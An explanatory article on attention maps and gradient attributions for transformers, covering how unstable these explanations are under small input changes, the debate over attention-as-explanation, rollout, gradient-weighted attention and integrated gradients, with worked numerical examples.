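# Attention maps and gradient-based explanations of transformers, and their instability under small input changes

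## What are attention maps and gradient attributions, and what makes an explanation unstable?

A transformer is a neural network that turns pieces of text or images into lists of numbers, mixes those lists in successive layers, and computes an output such as a label or the next word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The GPT, Claude and Gemini families of language models still build on it, according to the survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025). Such networks contain millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell just by looking at them why a given input led to a given output.

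Attention maps and gradient attributions are two common tools for finding out which parts of the input mattered to a transformer's output. An attention map displays the weights that the transformer already computes to combine information from different parts of the input. A gradient attribution measures how fast the output changes as the input changes. Both usually appear as heatmaps that colour some words or pixels more strongly than others. But the colours can change a lot when someone swaps a word for a synonym or adds faint noise to a photograph, even though the model's answer stays the same.

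### A film review on its way through a transformer

The review "a sometimes tedious film" comes from SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021), DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified it as negative with a confidence of 0.98. The steps below use this example and the sizes of BERT-base, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives: 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and 768 numbers per token (*A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs*, 2025).

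The software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that a transformer processes. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark (in models for images, a small square patch). BERT adds a special classification token at the front and a separator at the end. If each word counts as one token, the review has seven. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a learned vector of 768 numbers, and adds a vector that encodes the token's position, because attention by itself does not account for word order.

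Then comes attention. Within one head, three learned matrices turn every token's vector into three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the vector of token *i*, the head takes the query of *i* and forms its dot product with the key of every token *j* (it multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results). It divides each dot product by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the key vectors, 64 in this case. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because they suspected that large dot products push the next step into a region where gradients become extremely small. That next step is the softmax, which turns the scaled scores s into positive shares that sum to 1:

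a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

These shares are the attention weights. Suppose one head is updating "film" and, leaving the two special tokens aside, arrives at scores of 0 for "a", 1 for "sometimes", 2 for "tedious", 1 for "film" itself and 0 for the full stop. The exponentials are 1, 2.72, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, with a sum of 14.83, so the weights are about 0.07, 0.18, 0.50, 0.18 and 0.07. The head's output for "film" is the sum of the five value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Half of the mixture therefore comes from "tedious". For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the calculation is

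Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The 12 heads of a layer do this in parallel with different learned matrices, so one head can link adjectives to nouns while another does something else. The layer concatenates their outputs and multiplies them by another matrix, which brings the result back to 768 numbers. It then adds the vector that the token had before attention. This residual connection carries the token's old content forward alongside what came from the other tokens. LayerNorm then rescales each vector to keep its numbers within a standard range. Next, a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, followed by a second residual connection and a second LayerNorm. The next layer repeats the whole procedure.

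After the last layer, the classifier uses only the classification token's vector, which by then contains information from the entire review. It multiplies this vector by a matrix to get a score for each label, then applies a softmax to convert the scores to probabilities. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) showed in *BERT* that adding one such output layer and training the model further is enough to turn a general language model into a strong classifier.

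### What the two kinds of heatmap contain

An attention map is the table of attention weights for one head, or for some combination of heads and layers. For the seven tokens of the review, each head produces a 7-by-7 table. BERT-base has 144 heads, so it produces 7,056 weights for this sentence, and making a single heatmap over the words requires picking a head or averaging over many. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability as a "side benefit" of their design and printed maps in which some heads seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence. The weights record only how much of each token's value vector went into each update, not what the value vectors contained or what the feed-forward networks and the output layer did with the mixture afterwards.

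A gradient starts from the other end, at the output score. Pick one of the 768 numbers in the embedding of "tedious" and raise it by 0.01. If the score for "negative" rises by 0.03, the derivative of the score with respect to that number is about 3. The gradient is the collection of all such derivatives, one for each input number, and a computer obtains them together in a single backward pass through the network. For very small changes Δx it predicts the new score by a straight-line approximation:

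S(x + Δx) ≈ S(x) + ∇S(x) · Δx

Every word then has 768 derivatives, but a heatmap needs one score per word. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists two usual ways to get that score. One is to take the length of the vector of derivatives. The other is to multiply each derivative by its corresponding embedding value and add up the products. Either score is a gradient attribution. More elaborate variants include integrated gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

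Gradient attribution came from image recognition, where *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the gradient of a class score to mark the pixels that supported the class. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) applied it to text, using recurrent networks, which transformers later displaced. On "I hate the movie", the gradients were largest at "hate", as one would hope. On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, but its large gradients were in the second clause. Given only that clause, the same network confidently classified it as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause, where the gradients were small, to classify the full sentence. A gradient measures the effect of a slight change to the current input, which can differ a lot from the effect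 of a word's presence.

Both kinds of heatmap require reading the model's weights, activations or gradients, so both are internal-access methods. Model-agnostic methods only change the input and observe the output. LIME, for example, removes random words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, prefer internal access where they can get it because the explanation then derives directly from the model's computation, but they grant that model-agnostic methods are more flexible. In software that audits question-answering systems, they used a gradient method for the component that finds documents and a model-agnostic method for the language model that writes the answer. Calculating the model-agnostic explanation exactly takes a lot of computation, since it runs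 the model on every subset of the documents, and ten documents have 1,024 subsets. Someone who can reach a commercial model only through its public interface has to use a model-agnostic method.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model's output depended on, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often confuse the two. A heatmap with "tedious" in dark red is plausible because a person would have picked the same word. If the model had in fact learned to treat short reviews as negative, the heatmap would still be plausible but unfaithful.

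Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary explanation system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because coloured punctuation would warn them of an error, but none of the heatmaps would reflect how the model reached its answer. So neither human approval nor human performance can measure faithfulness. When the stakes are high, as when a judge reads an explanation of a predicted risk of reoffending, a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none.

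Researchers instead use indirect tests on the model itself. One is to delete the highest-scoring words and see whether the prediction changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, generalised this into a measure called infidelity. When the input changes substantially, the attribution implies a change in the score equal to the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its attribution. Infidelity is the average squared gap between this implied change and the real one, so lower is better. The result depends on which input changes the tester chooses, and other tests depend on other choices. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls evaluating faithfulness an open problem, because different tests can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation.

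### Stability and how to put a number on it

An explanation method is unstable if it gives very different explanations for two similar inputs on which the model makes nearly the same prediction. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) reports an example in which a ResNet image classifier labelled a photograph as a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308. For an altered version that looks almost the same, the probability was 0.7307, but the gradient heatmap was very different. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had searched for the alteration that would change the heatmap most, so the example shows that such instability is possible, but not how common it is.

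Their measure, in the form that Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, write it, is

max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where e(x) is the explanation for input x, and x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. It estimates a local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the explanation method magnifies a small change in its input. High values mean low stability.

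The condition that the prediction stays the same needs more care than it often gets, because a model's confidence can change a lot while its label doesn't. Sinha and colleagues reworded the film review one step at a time, always keeping the label "negative". Replacing "tedious" with "exasperating" left the confidence practically unchanged at 0.97. Also replacing "film" with "flick" lowered it to 0.86, and then replacing "sometimes" with "occasionally" lowered it to 0.57. At 0.57 the model is close to the opposite answer. A different heatmap is then weak evidence against the explanation method, because the output it had to explain has changed too.

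The literature also calls this property robustness, calls its absence sensitivity or fragility, and uses "stability" for other properties. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines an explanation as stable if the prediction stays the same when more features are added to those the explanation selected. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each explanation method 50 times on the same input to see how much the method's own random sampling altered the ranking. A plain gradient involves no sampling, so it would pass that test perfectly, however much it changes when the input changes.

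*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) compared pairs of explanations using rank correlation and top-k overlap, two measures that many later papers adopted. The scores below are invented examples for the review's four words and full stop, before and after the first rewording.

| Token | Score before | Rank | Score after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.04 | 5 | 0.10 | 4 |
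| sometimes | 0.22 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 |
| tedious / exasperating | 0.50 | 1 | 0.18 | 3 |
| film | 0.16 | 3 | 0.37 | 1 |
| full stop | 0.08 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation takes the difference d between the two ranks of each token and computes 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of tokens. Here the squared differences are 1, 0, 4, 4 and 1, which sum to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Kendall's rank correlation instead compares pairs of tokens. Six of the ten pairs keep their order and four swap, so the correlation is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

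Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring tokens that appear in both lists. For k = 1 it is zero, because "film" has replaced the adjective at the top. For k = 2 it is 50%, and for k = 3 it is 100%. The same pair of heatmaps can look entirely unstable or entirely stable depending on k, and a reported overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance. Sinha and colleagues compared the top half of the words, where two unrelated rankings would share about 50% on average. They also set negative rank correlations to zero before averaging, which raises the average whenever some rankings have reversed. Rank correlation also has a weakness on images, because it counts a reshuffling among thousands of unimportant pixels as heavily as a change at the top.

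A method can get a perfect result on all these measures while ignoring the model. If it always gives the first word the highest score, the second word the next highest and so on, it will have a rank correlation of 1 and full overlap under any rewording that keeps the number of words. Yeh and colleagues show formally that a "vacuous constant explanation" minimises sensitivity. They therefore judge sensitivity together with infidelity, and any claim that one method is more stable than another also needs to report infidelity.

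A change in an explanation is not always a fault. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many stability tests assume a model which gives similar answers to similar inputs must have reached them in a similar way. *ExSum* (2022) gives a simple counterexample, a decision tree that first checks whether one feature is above or below a threshold. Inputs with the values 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature go down different branches, which may use completely different features even if they end in the same label. If they do, a method that lists the same features for both inputs would score well on stability but be wrong about at least one of them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation instead of the change in the input.

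## Do attention weights show which words a prediction depended on?

A change in an attention map matters only if the map was faithful to begin with. Researchers have often presented attention maps as faithful, assuming that the words with the largest weights are responsible for the output. The best-known test of this assumption and the best-known objection to that test both appeared in 2019, and both used recurrent networks. Transformers complicate the question further because they have many sets of attention weights and process the information extensively after attention has mixed it.

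### The experiments of 2019

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studies BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and passes the weighted sum to an output layer. Each word therefore has one weight, and there is no need to choose between heads or layers. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, answering questions about a text, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

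Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, computed while holding the attention weights fixed, and with the change in the output when they left a word out. The average Kendall correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For the SST film reviews it was about 0.4, which means the two measures ranked roughly 70% of word pairs in the same order. The correlations between attention and the leave-one-out scores were similar, from 0.05 to 0.44.

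When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple "averaging" encoder, which transforms each word separately, attention and gradients agreed more strongly, with average correlations of 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that agreement was weaker with the BiLSTM because its hidden state for one word can contain information from all the others. A large weight on the hidden state for "film" may therefore reflect words other than "film".

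Noise in the order of unimportant words may have lowered these figures. Jain and Wallace replied that it should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, yet on average that correlation was more than 0.2 higher than the correlation of either measure with attention. They conceded that attention might still match the other measures on the few most important words. They were also right not to treat gradients as the truth, since gradients did badly on "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting".

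Their second expectation was that very different attention weights should produce a different prediction. In one negative film review, the largest weight fell on "waste", and the model's output was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means positive. Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights among the words 100 times without changing the hidden states. The median change in the output was 0.006. Across the datasets, they found many texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling changed the output little.

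They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output almost the same. In simplified form, with α for the original weights and α̃ for the new ones, the search was to

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ ε

where ŷ is the output and ε is 0.01 for text classification. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for two identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for two sets that have no word in common. The search often got close to 0.69. For the film review it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and still gave 0.01.

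Suppose the hidden state for "waste" would by itself give a score of −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.01, and the hidden state for "was" would give the same score because it has absorbed information from its neighbours. Any division of attention between the two words then gives the same output.

Patients whom the model classified as diabetic were an exception. For them, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search did not find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that reliably indicate diabetes.

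### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but not the search for alternative weights. The original weights come from an attention layer trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had set the alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. A binary classifier reduces an IMDb film review, which averages 179 words, to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same number. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

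Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions in which every word had the same weight. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the task of telling hockey articles from baseball articles, and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, 0.08 and 0.13, came from the hockey and baseball articles, which makes them poor evidence about models that do need attention.

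Next, they trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. The training minimised

TVD(ŷ_new, ŷ_old) − λ KL(α_new ‖ α_old)

The first term measures how much the predictions differ, the second measures how much the attention weights differ, and λ sets the balance between them. On IMDb, one such model had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention weights differed from the original's by an average JSD of 0.615. On diabetes, a similar difference in the weights (0.646) brought the F1 score down to 0.690. So alternative models exist, and for some tasks they are easy to find, but a single model that must work for every text is much more constrained than a search on one text at a time.

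Last, they tested whether the attention weights were useful to a different model. They trained a small network that processes each word in isolation and imposed weights from various sources on it. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
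| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network performed better with the original weights than with weights it learned. On SST and IMDb, it performed worse with the alternative weights than with equal weights. On the anemia data, it performed as well with the alternative weights as with the originals, perhaps because the two sets of weights were more similar there.

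Ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words, and Jain and Wallace had not shown otherwise. But this finding is about averages over a dataset, so it does not establish that any particular prediction depended on the highlighted words. The alternative models predicted about as well as the originals, yet their attention maps were mostly poor guides to which words matter, so accurate predictions do not guarantee a faithful map. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, but advise caution to anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction.

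A later study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), partly supported their view. It estimated how much information the hidden states at each attention rank carried about the output. In BiLSTMs with additive attention, the kind used in most of the 2019 experiments, hidden states with higher weights tended to carry more information, except when the weights were close together. Scaled dot-product attention, which transformers use, was a less reliable guide. Because the study measured information in hidden states, it leaves open how far each hidden state still represents its own word.

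### What changes in a transformer

That last problem gets worse with depth. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and compared the effect on the prediction with the attention weights of the classification token. The Spearman correlation was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five. Above the third layer, the weights were almost uniform. By then each token's vector contains information from much of the sentence, so it matters less which vector gets the weight.

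Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, show this mixing in a BERT model trained on film reviews. They compared the vector at the position of "ashamed" after each layer with the embeddings in the model's vocabulary. Through layer 9, the closest embedding was still that of "ashamed". After layer 10 it was that of the separator token, and after layer 12 the five closest included "2005", "courses" and "productive". A more sophisticated method might still recover the original word from such a vector, but an attention weight on that position in the last layer can hardly be read as a weight on the word "ashamed".

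Attention weights can also mislead because the value vectors they multiply differ in length. A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.3, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 4 contributes one of length 0.8. To account for this, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the transformed value vector in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). In BERT-base, the classification token, the separator, full stops and commas received very large weights but generally contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely offset each other. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were no smaller. An ordinary attention map leaves out these differences because it shows only the weights. Multiplying by length still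 doesn't account for direction, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel.

Models that generate text also place large weights on apparently unimportant tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. The sink is usually the first token. A head's attention weights for each token must sum to 1, so they cannot all be near zero even when no token holds information useful to that head. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this explanation with an experiment in which sinks did not appear in models of up to a billion parameters when sigmoid attention without normalisation replaced the softmax. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) suggests that the sink is usually the first token because tokens in these models can receive information only from themselves and earlier tokens, which makes the first token the only one available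 to all the others.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that a sink keeps the other tokens' information from mixing too much. If a special start marker always came first during training, removing it when running the model removed the sink. In models trained without the marker, the sink formed on whatever token came first. The literature review in *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites recent work reporting that the sink carries global information that affects the output. Leaving the sink out of a heatmap makes the other words easier to see, but it may also hide something the prediction depended on.

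### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a way to trace attention back through the layers to the original words. It starts from the residual connection, which adds a token's old vector to the output of attention. Let V be the matrix of vectors that enter a layer, and W the layer's attention weights averaged over heads. Ignoring the rest of the layer, the vectors that leave it are

V + WV = (W + I)V

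where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of W + I sums to 2, so dividing by 2 turns the entries back into shares:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

To find how much of an input token reaches a token in the last layer, multiply the shares along each path between them and add up the paths. Matrix multiplication does exactly this, so for L layers the rollout is

R = A_L · … · A_2 · A_1

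In an example with two tokens and two layers, each row of an attention matrix corresponds to the token that receives information, and each column to the token that supplies it.

| | Attention weights W | After averaging with I |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | [0.8, 0.2; 0.4, 0.6] | [0.9, 0.1; 0.2, 0.8] |
| Layer 2 | [0.2, 0.8; 0.5, 0.5] | [0.6, 0.4; 0.25, 0.75] |

Two paths lead from input token 1 to token 1 in the last layer. The path that stays at token 1 throughout has a share of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The path through token 2 has a share of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. They add up to 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for input token 2. The last layer's attention map alone would suggest that token 2 contributed more, since it gives token 2 a weight of 0.8.

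The result depends heavily on the residual connection. Multiplying the two original matrices without the identity gives token 1 a share of 0.48, so token 2 would have the larger share. Rollout assumes that the residual connection and attention each supply half of every vector in every layer. In a real model, the proportions depend on the vectors' lengths and vary from token to token.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the shares as the capacities of pipes and calculates the maximum flow from each input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the flow to token 1 in the last layer is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 from input token 1 and 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 from input token 2. The two flows add up to more than 1 because the method calculates each one separately. The computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so a text twice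 as long takes about 16 times as long to process.

On the verb task, the last layer's raw attention had a correlation of 0.29 with the effect of blanking out words, while rollout reached 0.71 and flow 0.70. This large improvement did not carry over to a DistilBERT trained on the SST-2 film reviews. On 100 sentences, that model's correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, all close to what unrelated rankings would give.

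Abnar and Zuidema also warned that both methods would favour early tokens in models that generate text, and that users would need to correct for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and found large distortions, though in its image experiments they were at the last two image patches. On the question-answering dataset SQuAD, rollout identified the relevant text with a mean average precision of 23.1. AtMan's own method, which suppresses the attention to each token and measures the effect on the output, scored 73.7.

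Rollout also leaves out the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the output layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the model's vectors change. Because of these omissions, rollout gives the same map whichever class one wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image transformers. For a film review with both good and bad remarks, it cannot separate the words that favoured "positive" from those that favoured "negative".

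### Weighting attention by its effect on the output

In 2021 Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dealt with this by bringing in gradients. For each attention weight, they calculate how fast the score y of the chosen class would rise if that weight increased. They multiply the weight by this derivative, set negative products to zero, and average over heads:

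Ā = mean over heads of (∂y/∂A × A)⁺

The multiplication is entry by entry, A is one head's raw attention matrix, and the raised plus sign means that only positive values are kept. The relevance matrix R starts as the identity, and each layer updates it by R ← R + ĀR. For a classifier, the explanation is the row of R for the classification token.

Suppose one head gives "tedious" a weight of 0.5 and the full stop 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A plain average ranks the full stop first, with 0.45 against 0.30. Now suppose the derivatives of the "negative" score are 2 and 1 for the two weights on "tedious", and zero for both weights on the full stop. Multiplying each weight by its derivative before averaging gives 0.55 for "tedious" and 0 for the full stop. The second head's large weight on the full stop no longer counts, because changing it slightly would not affect the score.

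Chefer and colleagues tested the method by removing tokens in order of importance score, highest first, and recording the model's accuracy as they went. The table gives the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area is better, because removing important tokens should make accuracy fall quickly. VisualBERT and LXMERT answer questions about images, and ViT classifies images.

| Method | ViT, image patches | VisualBERT, question words | LXMERT, question words |
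|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 36.52 | 32.56 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 40.77 | 39.29 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 17.32 | 31.66 | 21.61 |

Gradient weighting did best in all three. Rollout did better than raw attention on ViT but worse on the question words, so tracing attention through the layers does not always help.

Discarding the negative values is a choice that affects the map. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, tested alternatives on ViT. With absolute values, the map marked every object the model had learned to recognise and no longer distinguished between classes. With both positive and negative values, the map worked well on a picture of two animals, marking one as evidence for the chosen class and the other as evidence against it, but it was poor on pictures with a single object. A user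 cannot tell from the heatmap alone which of these rules produced it.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in one small model

The comparisons so far are experimental. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, instead worked out mathematically what three kinds of explanation give for the same model. Their sentiment classifier has one attention layer with several heads and a linear output. With a single head, its output is

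f(x) = Σ_t α_t s_t, where s_t = W_ℓ v_t

Here α_t is the attention weight that the classification token gives to token t, v_t is token t's value vector, and W_ℓ is the output layer. s_t is the score that token t would produce if it had all the attention. An attention map shows α_t but not s_t, which can be positive, negative or zero.

The gradient with respect to the token's embedding has two parts:

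α_t W_vᵀW_ℓᵀ + (α_t / √d) (s_t − f(x)) W_kᵀq

where W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, q is the query of the classification token, and d is the length of the key vectors. The first part is the effect of changing the token's value vector while its attention weight stays the same. The second is the effect of changing its key, which shifts attention towards or away from the token. This makes a difference only if the token's own score s_t differs from the weighted average f(x).

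Both parts contain α_t as a factor, so attention and gradients must agree to some extent in a model this simple. The high correlations that Jain and Wallace found for their averaging encoders are therefore weaker evidence for attention than they appear. Multiplying the first part by the token's embedding gives α_t s_t, the token's actual contribution to the output. Taking the first part's length instead gives a number proportional to α_t, which repeats the attention map.

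For LIME, Lopardo and colleagues replaced each removed word with an "unknown" token. For long texts in which each word occurs once, they showed that LIME's score for a word is approximately

1.5 × (α_t s_t − α_u s_u)

where α_u and s_u are the attention weight and score of the unknown token in the same position. Suppose three words in a long review have attention weights of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02 and scores of −2, 0 and 1, and the unknown token contributes nothing. Their LIME scores are −0.15, 0 and 0.03. The attention map puts the second word almost level with the first, although it had no direct effect on the output, and does not show that the first and third words pushed in opposite directions. LIME has a weakness of its own, as the formula makes clear. If the unknown token happens to contribute as much as the word it replaces, the word gets a score of about zero however much it contributed.

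The analysis is exact for the gradient and approximate for LIME, and the approximation closely matched the LIME software's output on real documents. The model has only one layer and no residual connections or feed-forward network, so the formulas do not apply directly to BERT. But raw attention weights leave out even more in a full transformer than in this one.

### How attention compares with Shapley-based scores

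*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) compares attention with other explanation methods on BERT models trained for three classification tasks. The strongest competitor to attention was SHAP, which is based on Shapley values from game theory. A token's Shapley value is the weighted average change in the model's output when the token is added to a group of other tokens, taken over all possible groups. SHAP estimates this by masking many combinations of tokens and running the model on each.

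Eggen and colleagues also calculated Shapley values from the attention weights themselves. In the simplest version, the value of a group of tokens is the sum of the weights that the classification token gives them, averaged over all layers and heads. Each token then adds the same amount to every group, so its Shapley value is its average attention weight. A second version first multiplies each weight by its gradient and removes negative gradients, much as Chefer and colleagues do, but it averages over layers instead of multiplying through them.

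In one test, Eggen and colleagues kept only the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, masked the rest, and checked whether the model still made the same prediction. The table gives the F1 scores for this agreement.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.630 | 0.570 | 0.746 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.897 |
| The same attention, weighted by gradients | 0.845 | 0.812 | 0.928 |
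| SHAP | 0.873 | 0.859 | 0.936 |

Raw attention is clearly better than chance, so the weights contain some information about which words matter. The choice of weights also matters. Scores based on the attention between ordinary words reached only 0.667 on SST-2, not far above random.

The ranking of the top two methods depends on the test. When Eggen and colleagues removed the highest-scoring tokens from IMDb reviews instead of keeping them, the model's output fell by an average of 0.236 for gradient-weighted attention, 0.178 for SHAP and 0.133 for raw attention. SHAP may also have an advantage in tests like these because it calculates its scores by masking tokens, as the tests do. The gap between raw and gradient-weighted attention is harder to dismiss, because both use the same weights from the same models. Gradient weighting requires only one additional backward pass, so someone who can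 obtain a model's gradients has little reason to explain its predictions with raw attention.

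## What do gradient methods measure in a transformer, and what do they miss?

Gradients improved attention maps because a derivative accounts for every step between an internal value and the output. Gradient attributions use the gradient of the output score with respect to the input embeddings instead of attention weights. The table lists the four main methods. S is the score for the predicted label, e_i is the embedding of token i, g_i is the gradient of S with respect to e_i, and b_i is the embedding of an uninformative baseline token.

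| Method | Score of token i | Question answered | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ‖g_i‖, the length of g_i | How fast can S change when e_i moves slightly? | One forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | e_i · g_i | How much would S fall if e_i shrank to zero and the slope stayed the same? | One forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | (e_i − b_i) · (average of g_i on the way from b to e) | How much of the difference between S(e) and S(b) comes from token i? | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
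| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | R_i, the relevance that reaches token i | What share of S does token i get if every layer divides its relevance among its inputs? | One forward and one modified backward pass |

The plain gradient and gradient times input use the same gradient but can rank tokens very differently. A token with the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 1) has a plain gradient score of √(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12, but its gradient times input is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, compared the two on BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. They replaced tokens one at a time with an "unknown" token, starting with the highest-scoring, until the predicted label changed. For BERT on the SST-2 film reviews, this took 50% of the tokens with the plain gradient, 62% with gradient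 times input and 61% with random scores. The plain gradient also did better in almost all their other comparisons. But its score is the length of the gradient, which is never negative, so it does not show whether a word such as "tedious" raised or lowered the model's output.

### Slopes where no word lies

A gradient describes how a transformer's output responds to very small changes in a token's embedding, but no change that small turns one token into another. Text differs in this way from images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter. BERT's vocabulary consists of about 30,000 tokens, each an isolated point in a 768-dimensional space. Real texts never contain the points in between, so training does little to make the model's output sensible there.

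The gradient predicts the effect of removing or replacing a word only if the slope stays about the same all the way from the original input to the changed one.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The slope can even be zero at an input that matters. Let x₁ be 1 if a review contains "tedious" and 0 if it does not, let x₂ do the same for "dull", and let the model's score for "negative" be

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

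Suppose a model outputs 1 for a review that contains either of two words and 0 for a review that contains neither. If the review contains both, slightly changing either input leaves the output at 1, so both derivatives are 0, and so is gradient times input. Deleting one word also leaves the output at 1, so its leave-one-out score is 0 too. Deleting both words would lower the output to 0, but all three methods miss this combined effect, a problem called saturation.

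Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with it. The method moves all inputs together from a baseline x′ to their actual values x and averages the slopes along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

At a fraction α of the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the inputs are (α, α) and the output is min(2α, 1). Both derivatives are 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by each input's change of 1 gives each word a score of 0.5.

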